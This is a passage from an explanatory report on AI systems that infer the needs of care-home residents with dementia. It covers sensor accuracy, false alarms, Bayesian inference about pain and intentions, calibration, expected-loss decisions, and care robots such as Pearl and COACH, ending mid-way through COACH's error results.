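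Real falls produced very different results in *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, a 2026 study by Kamo, Oyama and colleagues. They put depth cameras in the rooms of seven residents at a Japanese care facility for people with Parkinson's disease and related disorders. Software located 18 points on the body and sent an alert when their movement matched a fall. Two researchers, who did not know what the software or the staff had reported, watched the recordings and counted 74 falls in 6,272 hours.

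The software detected 39 of the 74 falls (52.7%). After an update, it detected 23 of 34 falls (67.6%) among residents whose recordings were not used in the update. In both cases, fewer than half of its alerts were correct. Staff recorded only 21 of the 74 falls, though every fall they recorded was real. Even a mediocre sensor can therefore detect falls that staff do not record, and the absence of a fall from a care record is weak evidence that nobody fell. The study excluded people with severe dementia and anyone unable to consent, so it provides little evidence about the residents least able to report a fall.

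Small numbers can also make the gap between volunteers and residents look clearer than it is. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* reports no false alarms in almost 29 hours with five young adults, against ten in 214 hours with nine care-home residents. At the residents' rate, 29 hours would produce 1.3 false alarms on average, and about a quarter of such periods would have none. The two groups may differ, but this comparison doesn't establish it. The system also caught the only fall that occurred, which is encouraging, but one fall is far too few to estimate how many it would miss.

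Researchers are only now testing some radar systems with the intended users. Imperial College London describes a project running in 2026 and 2027 as the first real-world home validation of its radar for people with dementia.

### Missing data and mistaken identity

In the study by García-Gutiérrez and colleagues, residents wore radio tags in the shared areas, and receivers on the walls located each tag once a second. When a tag was out of range, the database stored the gap as missing data. A simpler program might have recorded zero movement, and a resident who had spent three hours in the garden would appear to have sat still the whole time.

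A wearable left on a table causes a different problem. The receivers still pick it up, so the software gets readings without gaps that look exactly like those from a resident at rest. A pulse sensor in the device could reveal that nobody is wearing it. Otherwise the agent has to compare sources. For example, if Mrs Ellis's tag is motionless in the lounge while the pad in her bedroom chair detects a person, at least one of the observations is wrong.

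Kadem and colleagues report, from several studies, that people with dementia wore their devices between 50% and 70% of the time. This range is rough, because elsewhere in the review they report that one of those studies had problems with only 11% of its recordings. The timing of the gaps may matter more than their total length. A resident is more likely to pull off a wristband when she is agitated or her wrist hurts, and the data would then stop just when she needs attention.

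Mistaken identity arises because most room sensors can detect a person but not identify them. García-Gutiérrez and colleagues assigned each bedroom radar to the resident who lived there. That works while the resident is alone, but if her son visits and paces the room, his movement may be counted as hers. The radar reports how far away movement is, in nine bands each 75 cm deep, but not in which direction, so it can't distinguish two people who are equally far away.

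Staff can also trigger misleading sensor signals. *The Effectiveness of a Wireless Modular Bed Absence Sensor Device* reports 119 alarms from a bed sensor used with 31 older hospital patients. The researchers classed 81 as true, but two of these went off because nurses were moving the patient and had not switched off the device. The bed was empty, but an agent that recorded "got up unaided" would have been wrong, and it might have raised its estimate of the patient's restlessness as a result.

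A shared lounge combines these difficulties. *Designing a Telecare Product for the Elderly*, by Onyimadu, Harding and Briggs, listed several residents in one space as a known obstacle to recognising activities. Researchers have since proposed telling people apart by the way they move, which is hard when several residents use the same walking frame. Cameras that recognise faces would identify people more directly, but many residents and families would refuse the loss of privacy in a bedroom or bathroom.

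If Mrs Ellis swaps chairs with her neighbour, who can eat anything, an agent that identifies people by their chairs will apply the neighbour's care plan to her. It could correctly infer that she is hungry and still offer her a biscuit that is dangerous for her. The agent should therefore record how it identified someone, be able to enter "person unknown", and not offer food when the chair is its only evidence of who the person is.

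### Why most alerts can be false

A sensor will produce mostly false alarms if the event it detects is rare, even if it identifies everyone and performs as well on residents as on volunteers. The two measures of its accuracy are sensitivity, the share of real events that trigger an alert, and specificity, the share of uneventful checks that trigger none.

Take a home with 40 rooms where software checks each room every ten minutes through a ten-hour night. All the numbers here are illustrative. That makes 2,400 checks. Suppose that three of them coincide with an event that needs staff, such as a resident on the floor, and that the software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%:

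- True alerts: 95% of 3 = 2.85
- False alerts: 1% of 2,397 = 23.97

On an average night the home would get about 27 alerts, of which 24 would be false. With p as the share of checks that coincide with a real event, the general formula is:

share of alerts that are true = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Here p is 3/2,400, or 0.00125, so only about 11% of alerts are true. Even 100% sensitivity would hardly change this, giving three true alerts and 24 false ones a night. Raising specificity to 99.9% would cut the false alerts to 2.4 a night. Checking every minute at the original specificity would raise false alerts to about 240, although each check would be as accurate as before.

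A home could require two sensors to agree before it sends an alert. If both were as accurate as the first and made their errors independently, the home would get one false alert about every four nights. But the pair would miss a real event roughly every three nights, compared with every seven for one sensor. Errors are also rarely independent. A thick blanket or a badly placed wardrobe can affect several sensors, and keeps affecting them until someone moves it. False alerts therefore tend to cluster in certain rooms, where software can merge the repeats. For the same reason, a blocked sensor may miss the same resident all night.

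*Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* shows that a fall detector can have high specificity and still raise too many false alarms. One method had a specificity of 95.5%, but it made a decision roughly every half minute, so it raised more than five false alarms an hour. The most promising method detected over 80% of falls and raised one false alarm every two hours, which is already too many for one resident and would mean 20 an hour across 40 residents.

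Calculating specificity also requires counting the occasions when nothing happened, and continuous monitoring has no natural unit for counting them. Kamo and colleagues did not report specificity for this reason. A buyer can still ask how many events a system misses and how many false alerts it produces per resident per day. The figures from Kamo and colleagues imply about 47 false alerts in 6,272 hours, or one per room every five or six days. At that rate, a home with 40 rooms would get about seven a day, each of which takes a care worker away from someone else.

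## From observations to an inferred need

Suppose that every observation about Mrs Ellis is correct. She stood up three times in 20 minutes, and she left half her lunch. Neither fact names a need, so the agent still has to work back from what she did to why she did it. Developers have approached this step in four main ways:

| Method | Input | Computation | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
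| Personal baseline | Weeks of observations of one resident | Compares today with her usual pattern | "Unusually restless" | Reports a change without its cause |
| Plan and intention recognition | Actions, plus facts such as the time of day | Matches actions to known plans, or weighs intentions in a probability network | A ranking of what she may be trying to do | Relies on purposeful actions that she completes |
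| Pain or emotion classifier | Her face or voice | Looks for features that experts link to a feeling | A score or label | Misses feelings that do not show, and confuses those that look alike |
| Language model | Care notes, or sensor events in words | Generates an answer to a question about the text | A structured entry or an explanation | Gives a plausible answer where the record is silent |

A home can combine them. A pain score, for example, can become one more observation in a probability network.

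### Departures from a resident's usual pattern

A baseline method compares a resident with her own past. Suppose Mrs Ellis normally leaves her chair twice an hour in the afternoon, at random moments (an illustrative rate). The expected number in 20 minutes is then λ = 2/3, and the chance of three or more is:

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2) ≈ 0.03

A four-hour afternoon contains 12 20-minute periods, so with a 3% chance in each, she would reach three by chance about once every three afternoons. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false reports, but it would also miss some afternoons when something is wrong.

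*A Fuzzy Ambient Intelligent Agents Approach for Monitoring Disease Progression* (Doctor, Iqbal and Naguib, 2014) describes a richer baseline for people with dementia living at home. When a person changes something, such as a light switch, an agent records the action and the conditions at the time, including temperature and light level. It sorts the readings into overlapping categories called fuzzy sets, so 19°C might count as partly "cold" and partly "comfortable". It then derives rules such as "if it is evening and the room is cold, she turns on the heater".

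The agent adjusts its rules to small variations in habit and reports lasting changes to care providers, who interpret them. Leaving the interpretation to people suits the method because a change of habit can have many causes. In a care home, though, staff operate many of the lights and heaters, so the agent could learn the staff's routine and attribute it to the resident.

A baseline can also include signs of a need. If Mrs Ellis's hip hurt throughout the weeks when the agent was learning her normal pattern, the agent will treat frequent standing as normal and may report a change only when the pain stops. The agent has no baseline for a new resident, and an existing baseline goes out of date as dementia advances.

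### Plans and intentions

A man who puts water on to boil may want to make tea, cook a meal or unblock the drain. Sadri uses this example in *Intention Recognition with Event Calculus Graphs and Weight of Evidence* to introduce WIREC, a program that ranks possible intentions. WIREC treats the meal as more likely if he takes out a jar of pasta sauce, and the drain as more likely if he carries the water to the sink. It also considers his habits, what he is unable to do, and what he has found out, for instance that there is no tea in a cupboard he has looked in.

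The weights run from 0 to 1 and depend partly on how much of a plan is in place. If a goal has two conditions and the man's actions have met one, its weight is one half. A later goal that depends on this one and on another unmet condition has a weight of one quarter. The weights rank the possibilities but are not probabilities.

WIREC assumes that the person is rational, that the system observes all their actions in order, and that every action succeeds. Sadri left people with cognitive impairments to future work. Mrs Ellis could violate all three assumptions within a minute. She may get up to find the toilet, forget why, and sit down again. On her next attempt she may open the wardrobe, mistaking it for the bathroom. The program could treat the two attempts as the start of unrelated plans, although both come from the same urgent need.

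#### A network of causes, intentions and actions

A probability network handles uncertainty more directly. Pereira and Han, in *Elder Care via Intention Recognition and Evolution Prospection*, describe an assistant for an older person living alone, built around a Bayesian network. Such a network consists of nodes, each standing for something that may be true or false, and arrows that show which nodes influence which. Pereira and Han use four kinds of node:

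- Causes, such as thirst or a liking for television, make an intention more or less likely.
- Intentions are what the person may be trying to do.
- Actions, such as looking around the room, follow from intentions.
- Effects are changes that the actions leave in the surroundings.

Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Experts fill in these tables, although software could in principle learn them from data.

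In the published example, a man is looking for something in his living room, which may be a book, a drink, the TV remote control or the light switch. The light and the television are both on, and in that case the example's probability tables rule out the book. The probability that he is thirsty is 0.5. He wants a drink with probability 0.9 if he is thirsty and 0.1 if he isn't, so the overall probability that he wants a drink is 0.5. With the television on, the probability that he wants the remote is 0.8.

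The network then considers how likely he would be to look around in each case. The light switch has so little effect here that the table below folds it into "neither":

| What he wants | Probability before he looks around | Probability of looking around | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink and remote | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| Drink only | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| Remote only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.160 |
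| Neither | 0.10 | 0.011 | 0.001 |

The products add up to 0.431. Dividing the sum of the two rows that include a drink by this total gives 0.626, and doing the same for the two rows that include the remote gives 0.928. Both figures match the published results. These probabilities add up to more than 1 because each intention has its own node and the man can have several at once. The same calculation gives a 56% chance that he wants both the drink and the remote.

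With the television off, the results are 0.75 for the book, 0.55 for the drink, 0.50 for the remote and 0.01 for the switch. The system would drop the switch and keep the other three for a second stage, which compares each intention with plans for achieving it. According to Han and Pereira's *Proactive Intention Recognition for Home Ambient Intelligence*, the plans also indicate which further actions to check for. If the man wants a drink, for instance, he might go to the kitchen next. Once the system has identified an intention, it uses separate preference rules to choose a suggestion, such as tea instead of coffee late at night.

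#### Adding the circumstances

The same network can give very different answers when it includes when people last ate and drank. *Collective Intention Recognition and Elder Care* (Han and Pereira, 2010) extends the system to a couple in a kitchen. The man is looking for something and the woman is holding a kettle. From this, the network gives a probability of 0.478 that they are cooking and 0.667 that they are making a drink. When the network also includes that it is 6 pm, that the couple ate half an hour ago, and that they last had a drink at 2 pm, the probability of cooking falls to 0.021 and the probability of making a drink rises to 0.999.

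The change comes from simple rules. If someone ate less than an hour ago, the probability of hunger is zero, and if the last drink was more than three hours ago, the probability of thirst is 0.9. These rules make good use of a care record, but they depend on what staff wrote. A resident may take two bites at 5:30 pm and push her plate away. If staff record only that she ate, the agent will rule out hunger at 6 pm. No later evidence of hunger can correct this while the rule applies, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

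Zeros cause problems elsewhere in the tables too. In the living-room example, when the light is off, the network assigns a probability of one to the man looking for the light switch and zero to every other intention. If he is feeling around in the dark for a glass of water, the network rules out his actual intention.

Pereira and Han use constructed scenarios, not a trial with older people, to show that the method can work in principle. They also assume that the system perceives people's actions correctly. A more basic difficulty for care homes is that intentions differ from needs. Someone looking for a drink is acting on a goal, but a resident can be in pain or bored without trying to do anything about it.

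### Pain and emotion in the face

Pain may be visible even when a resident makes no plan to relieve it. PainChek, an app for people who cannot reliably report pain, scans the face for three seconds and checks for nine small movements associated with pain, such as tightened eyelids, a wrinkled nose or parted lips. A staff member then completes a checklist of 33 other signs, covering voice, movement, behaviour, activity and the body. Each sign counts as one point, so the maximum score is 42. A score of 0 to 6 means no pain, 7 to 11 mild pain, 12 to 15 moderate pain, and 16 or more severe pain.

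A person still supplies most of the assessment, including everything about the voice, though marketing may describe such a tool as artificial intelligence. Staff use it on a large scale. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor* draws on 2,125,022 assessments of 89,230 nursing-home residents in Australia, New Zealand and the UK over 5.3 years. An eldercare agent that watched residents through a camera could automate the nine facial signs, but it would need another source for the rest.

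#### How well the scores agree

*Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025) reports a test of the app on 63 dementia patients in six London hospital wards. It compares the app with Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia (PAINAD), a short scale on which an observer rates breathing, sounds, facial expression, body language and how easily the person can be consoled. Scores on the two correlated at 0.53 when patients were at rest and at 0.79 after they had moved, for example from a bed to a chair. Pain evidently shows more clearly when people move, which is a disadvantage for an agent that mostly observes people sitting down.

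The app's categories also missed much of the pain that the other scales indicated. At rest, PainChek classified 86% of assessments as no pain, while PAINAD indicated pain in 40% of patients and a third instrument, the Abbey Pain Scale, indicated at least mild pain in 43%. Part of the reason is PainChek's high cutoff, which places someone with six signs of pain in the lowest category. An agent should therefore use the score as well as the label.

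Two people using PainChek on the same patient at rest chose the same category 78% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.15. Because most patients fell into the lowest category, the raters would have agreed about 74% of the time by chance. Agreement was 0.76 on another measure designed for such lopsided data. The two raters' scores correlated at 0.71, so they often agreed on the order of the patients. Agreement about the few patients with more serious pain remains uncertain.

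One rater completed PainChek, PAINAD and the Abbey scale for each patient, so some of the agreement between these instruments may come from that rater's overall impression. The correlations are also for the total PainChek score, so they do not show how well the facial scan would work alone.

#### What a face can show

The case for reading pain from faces is strongest for people who can no longer describe their pain. *Faces of Pain in Dementia*, which analyses PainChek records from everyday use, argues that self-report is often neither valid nor reliable in advanced dementia, so carers have to rely on indirect signs. It adds that automated scanning can reduce health workers' known tendency to underestimate pain. Sampson and colleagues cite research in which facial signs of pain were fairly consistent across painful conditions and distinguishable from other negative emotions.

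A camera measures movement, and someone has to decide what the movement means. Software may correctly detect that a resident tightened her eyelids, but she might have done so because the sun was in her eyes. A resident whose illness has stiffened her face may be in pain and show little sign of it. Sampson and colleagues call self-report the gold standard for pain, but most of their participants had moderate or severe dementia, and they compared the app with observer-rated scales, which can miss the same hidden pain.

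Emotions are harder to infer than pain, because many of them have no scale that an observer can use to rate them. *Framework for an Intelligent Affect Aware Smart Home Environment for Elderly People* (Thakur and Han, 2021) proposes photographing a person's face after each small step of an activity and inferring an emotion from each picture. The system would combine these into an overall emotion and then a mood, and use the result to predict how the person will experience the next activity. The activity data for the demonstration came from a dataset recorded by seven men aged about 23, and only one man's data was used, covering activities such as desk work and shopping. The demonstration therefore provides little evidence about whether the method would suit elderly residents.

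Context can change the meaning of an expression or of its absence. *Quality of Life of People Living With Dementia Residing in Nursing Homes* used a language model to analyse observers' notes on residents in the Netherlands. Most observations were of passive activities in a few indoor settings, yet residents often expressed positive emotions, so passivity alone is weak evidence of boredom. The notes recorded negative expressions less often but in stronger terms, so a daily average could hide short periods of distress.

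### Language models and care records

Some of the missing context is in the care record, much of it in free text such as nurses' notes. A large language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can answer questions about a note without a separate program for each way a nurse might phrase it.

Pilz, Gebert and colleagues (2026), in *Prototyping and evaluation of a clinical decision support system in long-term care*, tried this in two nursing homes in Cologne, using information about 11 residents. They ran Llama 3.1, an openly available model, on a laptop inside each home, so the notes did not have to leave the building. They used it to search for 12 facts relevant to mobility, such as a fear of falling or days without physical activity. It could return "no indication" and had to quote the passage supporting each answer.

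Nurses fully agreed with 76% of 219 answers. Agreement was 84% for mobility and daily life but 69% for medical history, mainly because the notes were ambiguous or incomplete. In those cases the model could still produce plausible answers, and nurses had to correct it more often. The quotations made correction easier by letting nurses check the source of an answer. They would offer less protection if an agent used the answer without showing it to anyone.

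A separate set of expert rules then classified 78 possible care measures as recommended, discouraged or unclear for each resident. Nurses rated 72% of these suggestions correct. They accepted 88% of the recommendations but only 63% of the advice against a measure, possibly because some misread the double negative. Wrong advice against a measure is a safety concern because it can leave a need unmet. Two nurses rating the same suggestion agreed only 67% of the time, so 72% is a rough estimate of the system's accuracy.

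Pilz and colleagues found that routine documentation contained almost no information about pain that a model could use, so they had nurses fill in a new questionnaire.

#### The words staff use

*Adapting Generative Large Language Models for Information Extraction* (Vithanage, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used the same model to look for 83 signs of agitation and 37 risk factors for malnutrition in nursing notes from 40 Australian care homes. Adding a few worked examples to the model's instructions raised its F1 score by 19%. Fine-tuning, which means further training on notes people had already labelled, raised the score by 29% compared with instructions alone. Fine-tuning on one subject did not significantly improve results on the other, so a home that wants its software to recognise signs of pain could not expect much help from training on agitation.

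The test measured whether the model found what staff had written, and some of their terms already contain a judgement. The list of agitation signs includes "constant unwarranted requests for help", but the agent is supposed to work out whether a request is unwarranted. The list also includes facial grimacing, which the pain scales treat as possible evidence of pain, so a model with a perfect extraction score would still misclassify Mrs Ellis's grimace as agitation.

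When a need is rare, false alarms are again a problem. *Detecting spiritual pain in electronic medical records using large language models* describes an earlier, conventional program that searched the records of dying cancer patients for signs of spiritual pain, such as a loss of meaning. Its sensitivity was 0.82 and its specificity 0.84, but only 28% of the cases it flagged were real. These figures imply that about 7% of cases involved such pain. The newer language models performed comparably overall, so they are useful for choosing whom a nurse should talk to but far less suitable for deciding what someone needs.

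#### Sensor events in words

A language model can also work with sensor data if other software first turns the signals into words. In *TRACE* (2026), a system for recognising activities in smart homes, the model combines summaries from several recognisers with information about the context. It can sometimes infer a plausible activity in an unfamiliar home, an advantage over software limited to the sensor patterns of one building.

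The model still depends on those recognisers. If the chair sensor confuses Mrs Ellis with her neighbour, the language model may write a sensible explanation of what the wrong person did that afternoon. The researchers acknowledge that the background information can be incomplete or out of date, and list better handling of uncertainty as a next step. Even after recognising an activity correctly, the agent would have to infer the need behind it.

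### Bayes' rule for Mrs Ellis

The agent can combine its evidence with Bayes' rule, the same arithmetic that underlies the living-room example. It starts with a prior for each need, which is how likely the need is before the new observations. It then multiplies the prior by a likelihood for each observation, which is how often that observation occurs when the need is present. All the numbers here are illustrative:

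| Need | Prior | Likelihood of restlessness | Likelihood of a half-eaten lunch | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.0240 | 26% |
| Hunger | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.0180 | 20% |
| Pain | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.0240 | 26% |
| Toilet | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.0240 | 26% |
| No need | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0015 | 2% |

The products add up to 0.0915, and each final probability is a product divided by that total:

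P(need | observations) = P(need) × P(restless | need) × P(half-eaten lunch | need) / 0.0915

The agent is 98% sure that Mrs Ellis needs something, but it gives no single need a probability above 26%, and three needs are tied. An agent that picked the first need on its list would be wrong about three times out of four, even if every number in the table were right.

Based on restlessness alone, boredom and needing the toilet would be the most likely explanations, at 36% each, with pain at 18%. The lunch observation raises the probability of pain because people in pain often eat less. If the record showed that Mrs Ellis had just been to the toilet, the agent might cut the prior for that need to a quarter of its value. The probability that she needs the toilet would then fall to 8%, while boredom and pain would rise to 33% each.

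A negative pain score would make pain less likely but would not rule it out. Suppose a facial scan detects half the people in pain at rest and wrongly reports pain in 10% of the others. If it finds no pain in Mrs Ellis, her probability of pain falls from 26% to 16%, still slightly above its level before it rose to 26%. An agent that took the scan as proof that she was comfortable would ignore this remaining 16% risk.

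#### Where the numbers come from

The likelihoods require data on what residents do when they have a known need, and such data are scarce. *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (2026) describes a shortage of detailed records of how people at different stages of dementia behave and communicate during everyday tasks, and uses a language model to simulate these people. The simulator may help developers test software before it reaches residents, but likelihoods taken from simulated people would reflect the model's assumptions about dementia. Experts can supply estimates instead, as they did for Pereira and Han's tables, and the home's software should then treat them as estimates.

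Multiplying the two likelihoods also assumes that the observations are independent once the need is given. Among residents in pain, those who left their lunch would then be no more likely to be restless than those who finished it. That is doubtful, since severe pain can cause both. Suppose that 60% of residents who are in pain and have left half their lunch are restless, instead of 40%. The probability that Mrs Ellis is in pain then rises from 26% to 35%, and pain becomes the most likely need. In other cases, the assumption makes an agent overconfident. If two sensors register the same movement, an agent that treats them as independent will count one piece of evidence twice.

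#### Several needs, and needs left off the list

The table covers only cases where Mrs Ellis has exactly one need or none, but the nursing-home residents in Maryland had several on average. If Mrs Ellis is in pain and also needs the toilet, the two explanations have to share the same 100%, and the agent may discount one because the other is more likely.

Giving each need its own yes-or-no node, as Pereira and Han do for intentions, allows for several needs at once but makes the table larger. Each combination of needs requires its own likelihood of restlessness, which means 16 entries for four needs and almost 17 million for 24.

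One shortcut assumes that each need can independently make a resident restless. If pain does so with probability 0.40 and a full bladder with probability 0.60, the probability that neither does when both are present is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, so the probability of restlessness is 0.76. This keeps the number of estimates manageable, but it fails when one need affects the response to another. For example, a resident whose hip hurts badly may stay in her chair despite a full bladder.

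An agent can never infer a need that its designers left out. If pain were removed from the table, boredom and the toilet would each get 36%, hunger 27% and no need 2%. The probabilities would still add up to 100% before rounding, and the leading ones would be higher, so the agent would appear more confident because its list was less complete. The list already omits thirst, cold and a wish for quiet. An "other" category would leave room for them, but someone would still have to estimate how restless people with unlisted needs usually are.

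### When confidence does not match accuracy

These problems make it important to check whether an agent's probabilities are well calibrated. An agent is well calibrated if, when it gives a need a probability of 70%, the need is present about 70% of the time. Calibration is different from accuracy, because two agents can make the same guesses and be right equally often while one assigns those guesses much higher probabilities.

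The Brier score measures the difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the need was present and 0 if it was absent:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − result)²

Lower Brier scores are better. Suppose an agent always reports 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Its score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. If it made the same guesses but reported 60%, its score would be 0.24. The Brier score also rewards telling cases apart, so an agent cannot do well merely by repeating how common each need is.

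The evaluations of PainChek and of the nursing notes measured other things, such as agreement between scales or the share of answers that nurses accepted. A PainChek score is a count of signs, and the Cologne model gave answers without probabilities, so neither gives the probability that a need is present. Developers can ask a language model to add a percentage to its answer, but that number is also generated text, and they would have to test it like any other forecast.

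To test the agent's 26% estimate for Mrs Ellis's pain, the home would need to collect many occasions on which the agent gave about that figure and have someone assess the residents independently. With 100 separate occasions, the measured rate would still be uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. The uncertainty would be larger if the checks were repeated on the same few residents, because one person's afternoons tend to be similar.

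Good calibration across a whole home can also hide errors about particular groups. Suppose the agent gives a 26% probability of pain on 100 occasions, 50 involving residents who can speak and 50 involving residents who cannot. If pain was present on 12% of the occasions involving residents who can speak and 40% of the others, the overall rate would be 26%. The agent would look perfectly calibrated while underestimating pain in the residents least able to report it.

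## Deciding whether to act, ask or wait

At 3:10 pm the agent estimates a 26% probability for each of three possibilities: Mrs Ellis is bored, she is in pain, or she needs the toilet. If another observation raised the probability of boredom to 40%, boredom would be the most probable need and music the obvious response. But there would still be a 60% chance that she was not bored, and music would not treat pain. The agent therefore has to consider both how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do.

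### Expected loss

A loss is a number for how bad it is to take a certain action when a certain need is present. The expected loss of an action is the average of its losses, weighted by the probability of each need:

expected loss of an action = sum over all needs of P(need) × loss of that action given the need

The agent then takes the action with the lowest expected loss. Here are illustrative losses for three actions, with the probabilities from the previous section:

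| Action | Boredom (26%) | Hunger (20%) | Pain (26%) | Toilet (26%) | No need (2%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start music | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 5.3 |
| Wait | 2 | 4 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 7.1 |
| Send a care worker | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

Sending a care worker is by far the best choice here because it does no great harm in any column, although it is never the ideal response to boredom. Its loss of 2 represents the interruption and the time taken from other residents. The table is based on the optimistic assumption that the care worker always finds out what is wrong. If she overlooked pain half the time, and each oversight added 10 to the loss, the expected loss of a visit would rise to 3.3, still well below that of music.

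Music becomes the better choice only when the agent is fairly sure of boredom. Suppose the remaining probability is split evenly between pain and the toilet. The average loss from music in those two cases is 9, so with b as the probability of boredom, music beats a visit when:

9 × (1 − b) < 2, which means b > 7/9, or about 78%

An agent that started music as soon as boredom passed 50% would be choosing the most probable need and still making the wrong decision.

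The same arithmetic can justify a visit when a need is unlikely. If the only possibilities are pain and no need, waiting has an expected loss of 12 times the probability of pain, so the agent should send someone once that probability exceeds one in six. Most of those visits would find nothing wrong. Only about 11% of the night-time alerts in the earlier example were true, but if leaving a resident on the floor has a loss of 100, a visit is worth making whenever the probability that a resident is on the floor exceeds 2%. A high share of false alarms therefore does not by itself justify ignoring alerts.

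Multiplying every loss by the same amount doesn't change which action the agent chooses, so a home only has to judge how bad the outcomes are relative to one another. Those judgements can still change the choice. If a short-staffed home raised the loss of a visit from 2 to 6, the agent would start music, although nothing about Mrs Ellis had changed. The danger is that the home would be entering its staff shortage into the software as if it were a fact about what is best for her. Who may set these numbers is partly a legal question.

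### What more information is worth

The agent could also try to find out more before it acts. Suppose it could learn for certain what Mrs Ellis needs. It would start music if she was bored and wait if she needed nothing, with no loss in either case. In the other 72% of cases, it would send a care worker, at a loss of 2. The expected loss would be 1.44, compared with 2 if the agent sends someone straight away.

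The difference, 0.56, is the value of perfect information, the most that any question or extra observation can be worth. If a few minutes' delay would do more harm than that, perhaps because Mrs Ellis urgently needs the toilet, the agent should send someone without asking.

Information has value only if it could change the action. A test that raised the probability of pain from 26% to 60% might help the care worker who answers the call, but the agent would send her either way. Information is worth more when the safe action carries a larger penalty. If the penalty for a visit were 5 instead of 2, as it might be at night, the value of perfect information would be about 1.8.

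### Planning several steps ahead

The table covers a single decision, but the agent could start music, watch for two minutes and then send someone. To compare sequences like this, researchers often use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2006) call it possibly the most general way to represent planning under uncertainty for a single agent. For Mrs Ellis it would have these parts:

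- The hidden state is her actual need, which the agent cannot observe directly.
- The belief is the agent's current probability for each possible state.
- The actions include waiting, asking, starting music and sending a care worker.
- The observations are what the agent detects after each action, such as an answer or another attempt to stand.
- The reward is a number for how good an action is in a given state. A loss is a negative reward.

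The model also needs the probability that one state leads to another, since a full bladder gets more urgent and boredom may pass. After each action and observation, the agent updates its belief:

new belief in state s′ ∝ P(observation | s′, action) × sum over all states s of P(s′ | s, action) × old belief in s

The symbol ∝ means the agent then scales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the agent waits for two minutes, and Mrs Ellis gets up and walks towards the bathroom. Suppose also that residents who need the toilet do this 50% of the time and others 10% of the time (again, illustrative figures). If her need has not changed during the wait, the probability that she needs the toilet rises from 26% to 64%.

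A policy assigns an action to every belief. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. It may therefore choose an action with no immediate benefit, such as asking a question, because the answer will improve the next decision. Finding the best policy takes a lot of computation, because a belief includes a probability for every possible state and the planner has to consider every possible sequence of actions and observations.

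### Pearl, a robot that asked before moving

An early test of this approach with older people used Pearl, a mobile robot that reminded residents of appointments and led them there. *Towards robotic assistants in nursing homes* (Pineau, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2003) describes a POMDP with 516 states, covering the locations of the robot and the person, what the person wanted and which reminder was due. This was about ten times too large for the best exact methods of the time, so the team split the decision into a hierarchy of smaller ones.

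Pearl's main difficulty was understanding speech. In one exchange, the speech recogniser produced "go to the that pretty good what", and the robot asked where it should go. The next answer was just as garbled, so the robot asked whether the person meant the bedroom. It moved only after recognising the word "bedroom" in the reply. Each of these questions had a reward of −1, compared with 100 for going to the right place.

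Pineau and colleagues tested whether such questions were worth the time by comparing Pearl's software with a version that treated the speech recogniser's output as correct. For people whose speech was hard to recognise, the simpler version finished sooner because it asked no questions, but it made many more errors. In a second laboratory comparison, one version penalised every action equally and the other penalised a wrong movement more than a question. The version with unequal penalties asked for confirmation more sensibly and made significantly fewer errors, especially with the users whose speech was hardest to recognise. This directly supports setting penalties by harm, though the published results come from only three users in each comparison.

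The robot then spent five days in a retirement community near Pittsburgh. On two of those days, six residents with mild limitations took part in 12 formal test scenarios. Pearl delivered every reminder, and in 11 scenarios it led the person to the appointment. In the other, a resident told the robot she did not want help, and it returned to its base.

We can learn little from those results about inferring needs. Pearl worked from a schedule and spoken requests, so it was uncertain about what people had said but did not have to guess what they needed. The residents could also refuse. But Pearl's reminder software was meant to avoid annoying people or making them too reliant on the system, two aims that Mrs Ellis's table leaves out.

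### COACH, a handwashing assistant

COACH had to judge whether people with dementia needed help without relying on their requests. *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) describes a test of the system in a washroom at a long-term care facility in Toronto. A camera above the sink tracked the person's hands and the towel. The software used this to estimate which of five steps the person had reached: turning on the water, using soap, rinsing, turning off the water or drying. It also estimated how severe the person's dementia was and how well they responded to prompts.

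COACH could give a brief spoken prompt, a more specific one, or a spoken prompt with a video of the step. It could also call a care worker or keep watching. It usually moved from speech to video and called the care worker if neither worked.

Six residents completed the trial, five with moderate dementia and one with severe. Each washed their hands once per weekday for eight weeks, alternating between two weeks without COACH and two weeks with it. In the moderate group, the average number of steps completed without human help rose from 4.4 to 4.9 out of five. Interactions with the care worker fell from 1.7 to 0.6 per handwash. The paper reports this fall as 66% in its results but 60% in its abstract. The resident with severe dementia needed as much human help as before.

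The comparison favours COACH because the care worker behaved differently when it was in use. She normally stayed and prompted whenever she thought it necessary, but with COACH she waited in the corridor and came in only if the system called her or the resident seemed at risk or upset. Some of the improvement may therefore come from her intervening less. By a rough count, the moderate group completed 46 more steps without human help over 100 trials with COACH than without it, but only 25 steps followed a correct prompt. Mihailidis and colleagues noticed that residents sometimes resumed the task after a pause longer than most human carers would allow, which is a good reason to include waiting among an agent's actions.

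#### What the errors did

Raters watched recordings and classified COACH's behaviour at 750 points:

| | COACH gave a prompt | COACH gave no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Resident needed one | 147 | 18 |
| Resident did not need one | 152 | 433 |

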